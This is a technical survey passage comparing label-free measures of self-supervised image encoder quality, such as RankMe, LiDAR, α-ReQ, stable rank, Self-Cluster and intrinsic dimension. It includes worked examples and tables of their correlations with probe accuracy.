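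All three are patterns observed in experiments, so they could fail for a network unlike those tested. A probe trained on only a few labels can overfit badly. The link between embeddings and representations also depends on what the projector discards, and SimCLR's projector discarded nearly all the information about rotation.

### Tests on 110 networks

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five methods: SimCLR, VICReg, DINO and two variants of VICReg, one of them contrastive. Every network used a ResNet-50 encoder and trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet. Within each method, they varied the settings most likely to affect rank, such as the temperature or the weights of the loss terms, as well as the learning rate and weight decay. They measured RankMe on the embeddings and linear-probe accuracy on the representations, using ImageNet and ten other datasets.

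Among networks trained with the same method, those with higher RankMe generally had higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. The pattern also held for a probe with hidden layers on a dataset of scenes and for nearest neighbours on ImageNet. On satellite images, the networks were all so accurate that no pattern was visible.

On the car-model dataset, VICReg's most accurate network was not the one with the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues' theory allows for this, because rank stops helping once it exceeds the number of categories, which is only 196 here. Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary for good performance, but it is not sufficient, since some networks had full-rank embeddings and poor accuracy on ImageNet.

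The RankMe paper advises using the measure only to compare runs of the same method, because accuracy depends on more than rank. For example, VICReg's covariance penalty raises rank directly, whereas SimCLR's loss affects it only indirectly, so a VICReg network can have a higher rank than a SimCLR network without being better. People choosing between published encoders usually need to compare different methods, such as DINO and MAE, and this restriction rules that out.

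### Choosing settings without labels

RankMe is intended for choosing a setting, such as the learning rate, by training a network with each candidate value and keeping the value that gives the highest rank. If several values tie for the highest rank, Garrido and colleagues take the first to reach it. The table compares this method with choosing the network with the best labelled accuracy on ImageNet. All figures are linear-probe accuracies on representations.

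| Setting | ImageNet: chosen with labels | ImageNet: chosen by RankMe | Cars: chosen with labels | Cars: chosen by RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 55.7% | 51.1% |
| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2% | 67.9% | 55.7% | 54.0% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3% | 68.3% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
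| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.0% | 66.0% |

Across the nine settings tested, choosing values with RankMe lost an average of 0.4 points on ImageNet, and at most 1.4 points, for SimCLR's temperature. Some losses on other datasets were larger, including 4.6 points on cars for VICReg's covariance weight and 3.9 points on a counting task for SimCLR's temperature.

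A small loss in accuracy counts in RankMe's favor only if a worse choice was possible. For VICReg's learning rate, α-ReQ, another label-free measure, selected a network with 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet, almost 9 points below the one RankMe selected. In other cases, the choice made little difference. On Food101, one of the eleven datasets, every selected network is listed at 75.0% accuracy, so that dataset doesn't help compare the measures.

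Garrido and colleagues also pretrained networks on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species. Selecting VICReg's covariance weight by RankMe gave 36.9% accuracy on iNaturalist, compared with 37.0% using iNaturalist's labels and 35.6% using ImageNet's. RankMe was designed for this situation, where someone with an unlabelled dataset might otherwise tune on a similar labelled one. RankMe did worse at selecting SimCLR's temperature, giving 27.1% compared with 28.6% using either set of labels.

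Garrido and colleagues also had to cap RankMe manually at 2,048 in this experiment. The embeddings had 8,192 dimensions, and some had a RankMe above 2,048, the size of the representation they came from. A nonlinear projector can spread points into more dimensions, as twisting a flat strip of paper makes it extend into three, but it cannot add information.

RankMe gave mixed results when the networks were fine-tuned. Selecting VICReg's covariance weight by RankMe gave 79.7 on object detection, compared with 78.2 when selecting by ImageNet accuracy. With only 1% of ImageNet's labels, selecting SimCLR's temperature by RankMe gave 30.9%, well below the best available result of 34.6%. Selecting by linear accuracy with all the labels was only slightly better, at 31.3%.

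### Later uses of RankMe

Researchers have since used RankMe for comparisons it was not designed for. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares encoders trained with different objectives on brain scans, and finds that their order by effective rank does not match their order by accuracy at detecting disease. Garrido and colleagues' rule is to compare only runs of one method, so this mismatch supports their rule more than it counts against RankMe.

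*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in the Wild* (2024) plots RankMe against defect-detection scores, grouping the points by training method, encoder type and proportion of defective examples, and reports no correlation. This may be because detecting a defect depends on a few subtle directions in the representation, which hardly affect a count of all the directions in use.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that RankMe matched downstream accuracy in some comparisons but not others. It trained encoders on microscope images of tissue at various magnifications. Encoders trained on only four fixed magnifications had a lower RankMe at magnifications in between, and their accuracy often dipped there too. But the training scheme with the best worst-case RankMe had its rank advantage at the highest and lowest magnifications, and it was no more accurate there. The paper suggests that its tests on cancer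 subtypes may not need the fine detail visible at high magnification. It also acknowledges that RankMe may count irrelevant features along with relevant ones.

The kind of readout also matters. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on captioned pictures. Larger text encoders tended to spread the image embeddings more evenly, and linear-probe accuracy rose or levelled off. Zero-shot accuracy, which comes from matching an image's embedding to the embedding of a category's name, rose and then usually fell. With a medium-sized image encoder, it dropped from 38.2% to about 37% as the text encoder grew from 37 million to 145 million weights. Zero-shot matching depends on how the image and text embeddings line up, so rotating all the image embeddings would ruin it without changing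 RankMe or what a linear probe can do.

Arputharaj and colleagues, who compared 260 vision models, suspect that RankMe reliably detects collapse but does not capture quality well enough. In one controlled experiment, *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) found that RankMe rose even as known properties of the images became harder to read from the encoder.

### LiDAR: discounting what changes between views

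Thilak and colleagues' measure, LiDAR (Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank), addresses the problem in the noise example by discounting variation between views of the same photograph before counting directions. Noise differs between views, while the content that training is meant to capture stays the same.

The researcher takes *n* photographs and makes *q* views of each, in the same way as during training. Each photograph then serves as a category of its own, with its views as the examples. Let *e* be the embedding of a view, μ<sub>x</sub> the average embedding of photograph *x*'s views, and μ the average over all photographs. Two matrices describe the spread:

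$$\Sigma_b = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(\mu_x - \mu)(\mu_x - \mu)^{\top}\right], \qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{views}}\left[(e - \mu_x)(e - \mu_x)^{\top}\right] + \delta I$$

Σ<sub>b</sub> measures how much photographs differ from one another, and Σ<sub>w</sub> how much the views of one photograph differ. The small constant δ keeps Σ<sub>w</sub> invertible. LiDAR divides the between-photograph variation by the variation between views,

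$$\Sigma_{\text{LiDAR}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

and then applies the effective-rank formula to the eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> of the result, with shares *p*<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>/Σλ<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates. The variance between photographs is 9 in both, but the variance between views is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The second coordinate is much less reliable, because changing the crop moves it as much as changing the photograph does. Ignoring δ, the eigenvalues are 9/1 = 9 and 9/9 = 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and LiDAR is 1.38. RankMe, applied to all the views, uses only the total variances, 10 and 18. If the mean is zero, the singular values are proportional to √10 and √18, and RankMe is 1.98, which indicates that both coordinates are almost fully used.

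LiDAR's score of 1.38 is lower than RankMe's 1.98 partly because the two measures use different conventions. LiDAR takes shares of eigenvalues, which are variances, whereas RankMe takes shares of singular values, which behave like standard deviations. Squaring makes the shares more unequal, which lowers the score. LiDAR would score 1.38 and RankMe 1.92 if both used variances, and 1.75 and 1.98 if both used standard deviations. LiDAR's score is lower in both cases because it discounts the variation between views.

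LiDAR also handles the noise example correctly. Suppose the variances between photographs are 16, 4, 1 and 1, and the variance between views is 1 in every direction. Adding noise of variance 12, 15 and 15 to the three weaker directions makes the total variances equal, so RankMe rises from 3.60 to 4. LiDAR falls from 2.28 to 1.15, because the noise differs from view to view and so counts as variance between views. Thilak and colleagues also prove that appending coordinates of independent noise to an embedding does not increase LiDAR, apart from a small effect of the constants.

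### Stretching changes RankMe but not LiDAR

Multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix *A*. Σ<sub>b</sub> becomes *A*Σ<sub>b</sub>*A*<sup>⊤</sup>, and, leaving out δ, Σ<sub>w</sub> becomes *A*Σ<sub>w</sub>*A*<sup>⊤</sup>. The eigenvalues of Σ<sub>LiDAR</sub> are the same as those of Σ<sub>w</sub><sup>−1</sup>Σ<sub>b</sub>, which becomes

$$(A\Sigma_w A^{\top})^{-1}(A\Sigma_b A^{\top}) = (A^{\top})^{-1}\left(\Sigma_w^{-1}\Sigma_b\right)A^{\top}$$

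Multiplying a matrix by *A*<sup>⊤</sup> on one side and its inverse on the other leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so LiDAR stays the same. In the two-coordinate example, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 changes its variances from 9 and 1 to 900 and 100. Their ratio is still 9, but RankMe falls from 1.98 to 1.44. The constant δ makes LiDAR's invariance approximate, which would matter if the embeddings were shrunk until the variation between views was about as small as δ.

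In this respect, LiDAR matches an unrestricted linear probe, whose best accuracy is also the same for all invertible copies of the features. LiDAR therefore does not measure how content is organised over units, and encoders A and C always get the same score. It can distinguish A from B if the views have different speckle, because B's noise coordinate then differs between views and isn't counted. In that case B scores about 1 and A scores 2. If the views share the speckle, both score 2.

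The choice of views therefore determines what LiDAR counts as content. Colour counts unless the views include colour distortion. If they do, LiDAR discounts colour, even when it would help with the intended task, such as recognising flowers. A useless property that no alteration removes, such as a tint left by a particular camera, still counts in full.

LiDAR also measures how evenly the reliable variation is spread, not how much of it there is. Suppose the first coordinate in the example becomes more reliable because its variance between views drops from 1 to 0.5, while the second coordinate stays the same. The eigenvalues are now 18 and 1, and LiDAR falls from 1.38 to 1.23, although the embedding has improved. Making both coordinates in the original example a thousand times less reliable would not change LiDAR, because the eigenvalues' shares of their total would still be 0.9 and 0.1.

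### How LiDAR compared with RankMe

Thilak and colleagues' main test used I-JEPA, which trains by predicting the representations of hidden image blocks. In their runs, RankMe's estimate of the features' rank rose sharply early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. LiDAR started low and rose steadily, tracking accuracy more closely.

They trained I-JEPA networks with a grid search, varying the learning rate, the weight decay or the sizes of the visible and hidden blocks one at a time. They also trained 20 networks with random combinations of settings. For LiDAR, they used 1,000 photographs with 50 masked views of each. They also included augmented RankMe, a version of RankMe computed on altered images. The first table below gives Kendall's tau between each measure and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. It also covers SimCLR, VICReg and data2vec,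 a masked method similar to I-JEPA.

| Networks compared | RankMe | Augmented RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec, grid search | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR, random search | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR ranked the networks best in every row of the table except I-JEPA's random search, where augmented RankMe did better. LiDAR's advantage was smaller for DINO, which is not in the table. LiDAR scored 0.72 or 0.73 there, depending on which copy of the network it used, and RankMe scored 0.63.

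Thilak and colleagues think random search is the fairer test, because in a grid search all the settings except one are already well tuned. All three measures did well in the random search, perhaps because some random combinations were bad enough for any measure to score them low. The I-JEPA comparisons also include checkpoints saved during training. Accuracy usually rises as training goes on, so a measure that simply rose with time would correlate with accuracy. The VICReg comparison avoids this problem by comparing 32 networks at the same point in training. There, LiDAR's tau rose from 0.53 after 20 epochs to 0.81 after 100, while RankMe's fell from 0.45 to 0.21.

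A developer will keep only one network, so the accuracy of the highest-scoring network matters more than how the others rank.

| Search | Best available | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by augmented RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid | 70.6% | 56.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| I-JEPA, random | 69.0% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 61.2% |
| data2vec, grid | 60.4% | 48.7% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| SimCLR, random | 59.1% | 56.5% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

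In I-JEPA's random search, augmented RankMe had the highest correlation, 0.90, but selecting by it gave a network more than 15 points below the best. Kendall's tau gives every pair of networks the same weight, so a measure can order most of them correctly and still put the wrong one first. The network selected with LiDAR was also almost 8 points below the best. But on five other datasets it averaged 76.2%, compared with 74.9% for the network with the best ImageNet accuracy.

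RankMe's losses of 14 to 16 points on I-JEPA are far larger than any that Garrido and colleagues reported on ImageNet. I-JEPA lacks the usual projector, so Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe on the encoder's output. They also used the encoder's output, rather than the projector's, in their VICReg comparison. These results show that the rank of the encoder's output can be a poor guide, but they are weaker evidence against RankMe as Garrido and colleagues defined it, on the projector's output.

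### How much of the gain comes from altered images

LiDAR differs from plain RankMe in two main ways: it uses altered images, and it divides out the variation between views. Augmented RankMe makes only the first change, so comparing it with the other two should show how much each change contributes. In I-JEPA's grid search, tau was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.75 for augmented RankMe, a gain equal to 72% of the improvement from RankMe to LiDAR. This suggests that most of LiDAR's advantage there comes from using altered images. The share was much smaller for the other methods, at 17% for data2vec, 24% for SimCLR and 29% for VICReg.

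Even for I-JEPA, the altered images may not be why augmented RankMe did better than plain RankMe, because the two versions also used different features and different samples of photographs. Plain RankMe used the output of the student encoder, the one that training updates directly, on 10,000 images. Augmented RankMe used the embeddings that enter the loss, on 50 masked views of each of 1,000 images.

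Thilak and colleagues' results for I-JEPA's teacher suggest that the choice of features matters a lot. The teacher is the slow-moving copy of the encoder that supplies the training targets. Augmented RankMe on its output had a tau of 0.57 in the grid search, slightly below plain RankMe's 0.58. If altered images were enough to improve the measure, they should have helped here too.

Comparing LiDAR with augmented RankMe on the same outputs isolates the effect of dividing out the variation between views. In I-JEPA's grid search, dividing it out raised tau by 0.06 with the student's output and 0.11 with the teacher's. In the random search, it lowered tau by 0.06 with the student's output and raised it by 0.01 with the teacher's. The gains were much larger for data2vec (0.27), SimCLR (0.24) and VICReg (0.43). The evidence for LiDAR's central idea is therefore stronger for these three methods than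 for I-JEPA, its main example. Computing plain RankMe on the same I-JEPA features and photographs, with and without masking, would show what the altered images contribute.

### What LiDAR requires

How well LiDAR predicts accuracy depends on the layer it is computed on. For VICReg, Thilak and colleagues had to use the representations, because LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy when computed on high-dimensional embeddings. A developer without labels could not have discovered this. LiDAR also takes more computation than RankMe, since it requires inverting a large matrix and processing many views of each photograph.

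LiDAR also requires knowing how the training views were made. Each method makes them differently, so Thilak and colleagues, like Garrido and colleagues, compare only networks trained with the same method. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) considers the harder case of someone who has only the frozen representations. That person cannot compute LiDAR in its original form and can compute RankMe only on the encoder's output.

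## Other label-free measures and how well they predict accuracy

Someone who has downloaded an encoder without its projector can still run images through it and compute statistics of the representations. Researchers have proposed at least six such statistics besides RankMe and LiDAR. Most summarise how the features spread across directions, as RankMe does, while others use the distances between the images' representations.

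Let *X* be the table of representations, with one row for each of *N* images, one column for each of *d* units, and the mean of each column subtracted. Its singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>, …, in decreasing order, measure the spread in each direction. Their squares, divided by *N* − 1, are the variances λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub>, …, which make up the spectrum. Like RankMe, every measure based on the spectrum stays the same when the features are rotated or shuffled among the images.

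### The slope of the spectrum

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, observed that the variances of trained networks' features roughly follow a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

If α is 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and the third direction has one-third. If α is 0, all directions have equal variance. A power law is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic axes, so the researcher finds α by fitting a line to the spectrum on those axes. For variances of 16, 4, 1 and 1, α is about 2.2.

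Unlike RankMe, α has an ideal value in the middle of its range, near 1. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the work. First, recordings from the visual cortex of mice show variances that fall off with α close to 1. Second, in the theory of linear regression with infinitely many features, a model that fits noisy training data exactly can still predict new data well, but the only power law that allows this has α equal to 1 and a further logarithmic factor. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is much less restrictive for a finite number of features, where many other spectra work too, so the case for 1 as the ideal value in real networks depends on experiments.

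In those experiments, α tracked accuracy over a wide range of settings for the self-supervised method Barlow Twins, while the training loss did not. *α-ReQ*, a summary published by the Montreal research institute Mila, describes a suitable α as necessary but not sufficient for good features, and suggests using α to narrow down the candidates before training any probes.

Garrido and colleagues could not reproduce the pattern in their networks. Accuracy did not tend to rise as α approached 1, whether they measured α on representations or embeddings, although choosing settings by α still often worked. They also found that the power law fits collapsed embeddings badly, so α is hardest to interpret when a developer most needs a warning that the embeddings have collapsed.

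The result also depends on which part of the spectrum the researcher fits the line to. In a comparison of 260 models, described below, Arputharaj and colleagues normally ended the fit nine-tenths of the way along the spectrum. On a dataset of flowers, the rank correlation between α and accuracy was 0.32 with this fit, but −0.29 when they ended the fit halfway along. If 1 were the ideal value of α, accuracy should fall as α moves away from 1 in either direction. With their usual fit, accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the six main datasets, and on three it rose.

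### Stable rank and the condition number

Bobby He and Mete Ozay proposed NE-Sum in 2022 to measure how close features are to having equal variance in every direction. It is the total variance divided by the largest variance. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023), in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, proposed stable rank, which is the same quantity when the features are centred:

$$\text{NE-Sum} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

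The score runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to *d*, when every direction has the same variance. Higher scores are supposed to be better. Tsitsulin and colleagues argue that well-spread features should be hard to approximate from a small sample of images, and that stable rank reflects this difficulty.

For centred features with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, stable rank is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/16 = 1.375. RankMe gives 3.36 for the same values. The two scores are far apart because they give the strongest direction different weight, which a family of entropies makes clear. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, a study mainly of language models, define it as

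$$S_a = \frac{1}{1-a}\log \sum_i p_i^{\,a}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where the order *a* is a number the researcher chooses. The exponential of *S*<sub>a</sub> is a count of directions, and the higher the order, the more the count depends on the largest share. In the example, the count is 2.28 at order 1 (the limit of the formula) and 1.77 at order 2. As the order grows without limit, the count falls to 1.375, which is the stable rank.

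Stable rank is therefore poor at detecting missing weak directions. If the two singular values of 1 drop to 0, half the directions are lost, but stable rank falls only from 1.375 to 1.25. RankMe falls from 3.36 to 1.89.

The condition number, which Tsitsulin and colleagues also tested, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

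In the example, the condition number is 4/1 = 4. It is used because in regression the weight on each direction is inversely proportional to that direction's singular value. The same small error in the labels shifts the weight four times as far in a direction with singular value 1 as in one with singular value 4. A low condition number means more stable weights, so lower should be better.

Only two singular values affect κ, so features with values 4, 4, 4 and 1 and features with values 4, 1, 1 and 1 both score 4, though their stable ranks are 3.06 and 1.19. Because κ leaves out zeros, it oddly improves from 4 to 2 if the last two directions in the original example collapse completely.

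### Measures built from pairs of images

Tsitsulin and colleagues' own measure, Self-Cluster, begins by scaling every representation to length 1. Let *m* be the average squared cosine over all pairs of different images. If the representations pointed in random directions, *m* would be about 1/*d*, and if they all lay along one line, it would be 1. Self-Cluster places *m* on a scale between these two values:

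$$\text{Self-Cluster} = \frac{m - 1/d}{1 - 1/d}$$

The published formula omits the squaring, but without it the measure could not reach its stated maximum of 1. A lower score should be better, because contrastive methods such as SimCLR are designed to spread images evenly in all directions.

Despite its name, Self-Cluster can miss clusters. Encoder A, which outputs shape and texture, puts its pictures in four tight groups at the corners of a square. In a large dataset, a quarter of the pairs share a corner and have a cosine of 1, a quarter are at opposite corners and have a cosine of −1, and half are at neighbouring corners and have a cosine of 0. The average squared cosine is 0.5, which equals 1/*d*, so Self-Cluster is 0, as it would be for points spread evenly around a circle.

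For large datasets, *m* is the sum of squared shares in Skean and colleagues' order-2 entropy, calculated on the scaled vectors, so Self-Cluster is closely related to effective rank. Like RankMe, it does not subtract the mean, so adding 10 to both of encoder A's coordinates raises the encoder's score from 0 to 0.98.

Danqi Liao and colleagues' diffusion spectral entropy (DSE) also uses pairs. It turns each distance into a similarity, rescales the similarities so that crowded regions do not dominate, and takes the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues:

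$$G_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad K = DGD, \qquad \text{DSE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *D* is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/√(Σ<sub>k</sub>*G*<sub>ik</sub>), the *p*<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of *K* divided by their sum, and the bandwidth *s* sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar. If the images form *g* tight, distant groups, and *s* is larger than the distances within groups but smaller than the distances between them, *K* has *g* eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so DSE is log *g*. A higher DSE is supposed to be better because a richer structure would give a linear probe more to use.

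*Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) reports that DSE rose with test accuracy in each of three groups of 200 small image classifiers. All the networks had fixed starting weights and differed only in training settings such as the learning rate, so the study provides little evidence on whether DSE helps in choosing between different methods or architectures.

The bandwidth largely determines what DSE measures. Arputharaj and colleagues set it to 10. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so every similarity lies between e<sup>−0.02</sup> = 0.98 and 1, and even images with opposite vectors count as nearly identical. They show that with a bandwidth this large, DSE depends on the same cosines as Self-Cluster. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.998 or stronger on all six of their main datasets, so their results for Self-Cluster also cover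 DSE at this bandwidth. DSE might behave differently with a smaller bandwidth.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point on the surface the features form. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however much it twists.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates it from distances alone. For each image, the researcher finds the distance *r*<sub>1</sub> to the nearest other image and the distance *r*<sub>2</sub> to the second nearest, and computes μ = *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>. If the points are spread about evenly over a small region of dimension *D*, then

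$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \mu^{-D}$$

On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only one in 1,024 does, because there is so much more room just beyond the first neighbour. The value of *D* that makes the observed ratios most likely is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

If the second neighbour is typically about 11% farther away than the first, the average logarithm is 0.1 and the estimate is 10. The method somewhat underestimates true values above 20.

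Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied this method to supervised convolutional networks in 2019. They found that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer classified new images more accurately. This seems to contradict RankMe, where a higher count of directions is better.

The two can go together because intrinsic dimension is a local count and effective rank a global one. Suppose an encoder places its images evenly along the curve

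$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \cos 3t, \sin 3t, \cos 4t, \sin 4t)$$

as *t* goes from 0 to 2π. One number, *t*, fixes the position of any image, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of ½, and no two coordinates are correlated. All eight singular values are therefore equal, and RankMe and stable rank both reach their maximum of 8.

Both properties can help a classifier. On the plain circle (cos *t*, sin *t*), a linear probe can separate only one arc from the rest. On the twisted curve, a probe with a weight of 1 on cos 4*t* divides the curve into eight arcs that alternate between two classes. The low intrinsic dimension means nearby images differ in only one respect, so they are more likely to share a label.

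Noise can also make features look worse on one measure and better on the other. Adding enough independent noise to all eight coordinates to blur the curve raises its estimated intrinsic dimension, which is a worse score, but leaves RankMe at 8. In features with an uneven spectrum, noise also raises RankMe, which is a better score.

However, a lower intrinsic dimension is not always better. An encoder that outputs only a photograph's brightness has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but loses all other content. Properties such as pose and lighting each add to the dimension if the features record them, so a low value can mean that the encoder has removed noise or that it has lost content. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't show how content is distributed across units, because the estimate stays the same when the features are rotated or, given enough images, stretched.

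### A score for single images

All these measures give one number for a whole set of images. *Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification using Discriminative Features* (Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Q-score, which instead gives each image a number meant to predict whether a linear probe will classify it correctly.

The calculation has three steps:

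1. Scale each representation to length 1 and find its highly active units, which are those more than four standard deviations above that representation's own mean.
2. Count how often each unit is highly active across the dataset. Keep the units between the 50th and 95th percentiles of this count, which Kalibhat and colleagues call discriminative.
3. For each image, average how far its highly active discriminative units lie above its mean.

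In symbols, if *h*<sub>ij</sub> is the value of unit *j* for image *i*, μ<sub>i</sub> is the mean of that image's representation, *L*<sub>i</sub> is the set of its highly active units and *D* is the set of discriminative units,

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{|L_i \cap D|}\sum_{j \in L_i \cap D} (h_{ij} - \mu_i)$$

Suppose a representation of 2,048 numbers has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the threshold is 0.09. If three discriminative units exceed it, with values of 0.11, 0.16 and 0.21, the Q-score is 0.15.

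The middle range is meant to pick out units linked to particular categories. In SimCLR, for example, one such unit responds to stripes and is active for most zebras. Units active for very few images probably reflect rare details, and those active for very many probably reflect general properties such as colour. Kalibhat and colleagues could discard up to 40% of the units this way with little loss of linear-probe accuracy. They compared different ranges using accuracy measured with labels, so labels may have influenced the choice of percentiles even though the score can be computed without them.

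They describe the Q-score as reliable, which overstates the results on the full ImageNet dataset. For eight self-supervised ResNet-50s, the chance that a correctly classified image scored higher than a misclassified one was between 57% and 65%, compared with 50% for random scores. The main figure they report is an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.8 out of 100, for the method BYOL. But the linear probe on BYOL's features classified 69.1% of images correctly, so random scores would have reached about 69.

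Kalibhat and colleagues also trained the networks further with a term that raises low Q-scores. Linear-probe accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score became less informative. For SimCLR, the chance that a correctly classified image scored higher than a misclassified one fell from 65% to 60%, because the extra training raised the scores of both kinds of image.

The Q-score depends on individual units, so rotating the features would change it, whereas the measures described so far would stay the same. It therefore requires a network whose individual units are meaningful. Kalibhat and colleagues restrict it to ResNets, whose final features come after a ReLU and are mostly near zero, and note that their observations do not directly apply to Vision Transformers.

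### An early test on classifiers and graphs

Tsitsulin and colleagues compared several whole-dataset measures on more than 1,000 pretrained image classifiers, most of them supervised. On ImageNet's validation images, only NE-Sum, stable rank and Self-Cluster correlated significantly with accuracy. RankMe did not, even when divided by the number of units. They also tested a smaller group of models, chosen as the most accurate for their size or speed, on the training images. There, α and the condition number also correlated with accuracy.

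They included one measure that does not depend on the spectrum, coherence, which is based on the image with the most influence on a regression. If *U* holds the left singular vectors of the features, with one row per image, an image's leverage is the squared length of its row. A leverage of 1 means that the image's own label fully determines its prediction. Coherence is the largest leverage multiplied by *N*/*d*. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix doesn't change any image's leverage, so stretching doesn't affect coherence, as with LiDAR. But coherence depends on the most extreme image, and even samples of 65,536 images did not bring it within 50% of its value for the full dataset. RankMe, NE-Sum and stable rank needed 8,192 images to come within 10%, and α and the condition number needed 32,768.

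In a second experiment, Tsitsulin and colleagues tested whether the measures keep the same meaning outside images. They used a method that gives each node of a graph, such as each paper in a citation graph, a vector based on its connections. They then deleted connections and checked whether each measure followed the fall in accuracy at labelling the nodes. RankMe's average correlation with accuracy was 0.45 when they deleted connections at random, but −0.47 when they deleted them in a way that kept the graph in one piece. The sign also flipped for α, NE-Sum, stable rank and the condition number.

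Coherence had the strongest correlations with accuracy, at 0.95 and 0.99. Self-Cluster's correlations were also both positive, at 0.55 and 0.60, so more clustered vectors tended to give better accuracy, whereas for images a lower score is supposed to be better. Whether an even spread helps evidently depends on the kind of data and how the vectors were trained.

### Two hundred and sixty vision models

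Arputharaj and colleagues ran the largest test so far, comparing 260 vision models. These include 209 supervised models, 32 that they class as self-supervised, and 19 trained with self-supervision and then with labels. The main results use six datasets: CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories), ImageNet, Food-101, Flowers-102, Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land use).

They scored every model with two probes. One is a linear probe that they calculated in a single step by regression instead of training it gradually:

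$$W = (X^{\top}X + 0.001\,I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where *Y* has a 1 in the column of each image's correct category and zeros elsewhere. The other gives each test image the label of its single nearest neighbour. To allow for the many closely related models, they based their significance tests on resampling groups of models instead of single ones.

The table gives Spearman's rho between each measure and the regression probe's accuracy across all 260 models. The sign after each measure's name gives the direction of correlation its supporters would expect, and correlations in italics are not significant.

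| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe (+) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | *0.09* | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| NE-Sum (+) | 0.23 | *0.10* | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Condition number (−) | 0.33 | *0.16* | 0.27 | *0.15* | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Self-Cluster (−) | *−0.18* | *−0.09* | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.27 | *0.09* |
| Intrinsic dimension (−) | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

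Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is the most reliable predictor of accuracy. It is the only measure that correlates significantly with accuracy on all six datasets, and the nearest-neighbour probe gave similar figures. But intrinsic dimension has the strongest correlation on only three of the six datasets, and RankMe predicted accuracy much better on scenes and satellite images.

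By a standard approximation, a rho of −0.60 means that the model with the lower intrinsic dimension is more accurate in about 71% of pairs. A rho of −0.18 corresponds to only about 56%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Larger models could have both a lower intrinsic dimension and higher accuracy without either causing the other. Arputharaj and colleagues checked this by controlling for the number of weights. Intrinsic dimension still predicted accuracy on five datasets, including ImageNet, where the correlation was −0.67. On Places-365, the correlation dropped to −0.02.

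### RankMe and the width of the features

RankMe looked like a much better predictor of accuracy when Arputharaj and colleagues compared only models with the same type of architecture. Across four architecture types and six datasets, its correlation with accuracy was significant and positive in 23 of 24 comparisons, and often above 0.8. Intrinsic dimension had a significant negative correlation in 16.

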